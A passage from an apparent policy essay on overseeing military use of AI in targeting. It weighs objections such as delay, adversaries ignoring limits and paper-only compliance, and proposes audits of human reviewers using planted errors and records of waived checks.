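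Delay is a much more serious objection when a target may move within minutes than when it is a fixed site. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours limits, accepts that the side that can observe and decide faster has an advantage. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general who supports legislative oversight, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the difficulty would be loosening the restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves. A rule can allow for both problems by setting shorter checks for moving targets and expiring unless Congress renews it.

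An enemy may also ignore any limits. This is a strong objection to a moratorium, because outsiders can count missile silos from space but can't see whether a headquarters used software to rank its targets. It is a much weaker objection to testing and record-keeping, which help a force avoid wasting missiles and killing its own troops even if no other force does them.

In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026), Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes the Pentagon's present approach as a decision to "sprint as fast as we can with scissors". Hegseth told senators that "we follow the law and humans make decisions". These descriptions could both be accurate because, as Lyngaas reports, the law sets no explicit limits on where commanders may use AI in the targeting process.

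The most serious objection to oversight is that units will comply only on paper. Toh warns that general criteria such as "safety" may become a box-checking exercise unless agencies turn them into specific requirements. The cancelled Biden guidance also gave agencies wide discretion to waive its safeguards. An officer can tick a box marked "A human carefully reviewed this target" as easily as one marked "safe", and can do so in 20 seconds.

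Outsiders can make it harder to approve targets without real review by asking for results instead of signatures. A ministry could require each command to report what share of deliberately planted errors its reviewers caught, and let an inspector choose the errors. A legislature could ask how often commanders waived a check and what was found when samples of those files were later reviewed. A commander who waived the check on 900 of 1,000 targets would then have to explain why, even if every form was complete.
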